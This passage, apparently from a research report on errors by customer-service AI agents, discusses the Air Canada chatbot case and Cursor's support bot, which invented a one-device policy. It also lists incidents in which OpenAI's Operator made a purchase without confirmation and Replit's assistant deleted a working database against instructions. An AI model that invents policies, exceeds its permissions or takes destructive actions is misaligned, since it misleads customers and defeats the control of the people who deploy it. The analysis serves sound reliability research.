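The cause of the contradiction is unknown. Moffatt visited the website on November 11, 2022 (Hong and Foster, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*), almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have used a fixed script that an employee had written incorrectly or failed to update, but a neural model that misinterpreted the policy could have produced the same sentence. The case is good evidence that a company can be liable for such a contradiction, but weak evidence about neural systems.

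### Cursor and other public failures

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor, found that the program logged them out when they switched between computers. One wrote to customer support, and a bot that signed itself "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy and that the reply had come from an AI support bot. By then, some customers had announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions.

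The reply was KBI if the bot had a complete list of the company's policies or a document that allowed several devices, and an invention if its documents didn't mention devices. The bot may have guessed at an explanation for the logouts because it had no real one. Kalai and colleagues expect this behaviour from models whose training rewarded guessing, but we can't confirm that it happened here without a record of the bot's input.

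Rabanser and colleagues mention three more incidents but don't trace their causes. A chatbot run by New York City gave businesses illegal advice, which counts as KBI only if its documents contained the relevant law. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's working database despite instructions not to. The last two are wrong actions rather than false statements, and neither system was a customer-service agent. Deleting the database conflicts with the current request (QI) or with the conversation history (HI), depending on when the user gave the instructions.

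Public cases like these prove that such errors happen outside tests and cost money or drive customers away, but not how often they happen. A wrong reply becomes public only if the customer notices it, keeps proof and pursues the matter, as Moffatt did for months. Many customers never do, and some, like those in Shourya and colleagues' scripts, never notice the mistake. Surveys don't measure how often these errors happen either. Rabanser and colleagues cite one by Anthropic in which over 80,000 people most often named unreliability as their concern about AI, but it only measures what people worry about.

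Benchmark scores don't measure how often a deployed agent makes errors, because benchmark designers choose tasks that are hard enough to separate good agents from bad ones. A company could estimate its agent's error rate by checking a random sample of its own conversations against its tool logs, which would also narrow down the cause of each error. For example, if Cursor's bot retrieved the correct rule, it misread or ignored it. If it retrieved an old rule, the knowledge base was at fault, and if the search returned nothing, the bot made the policy up.
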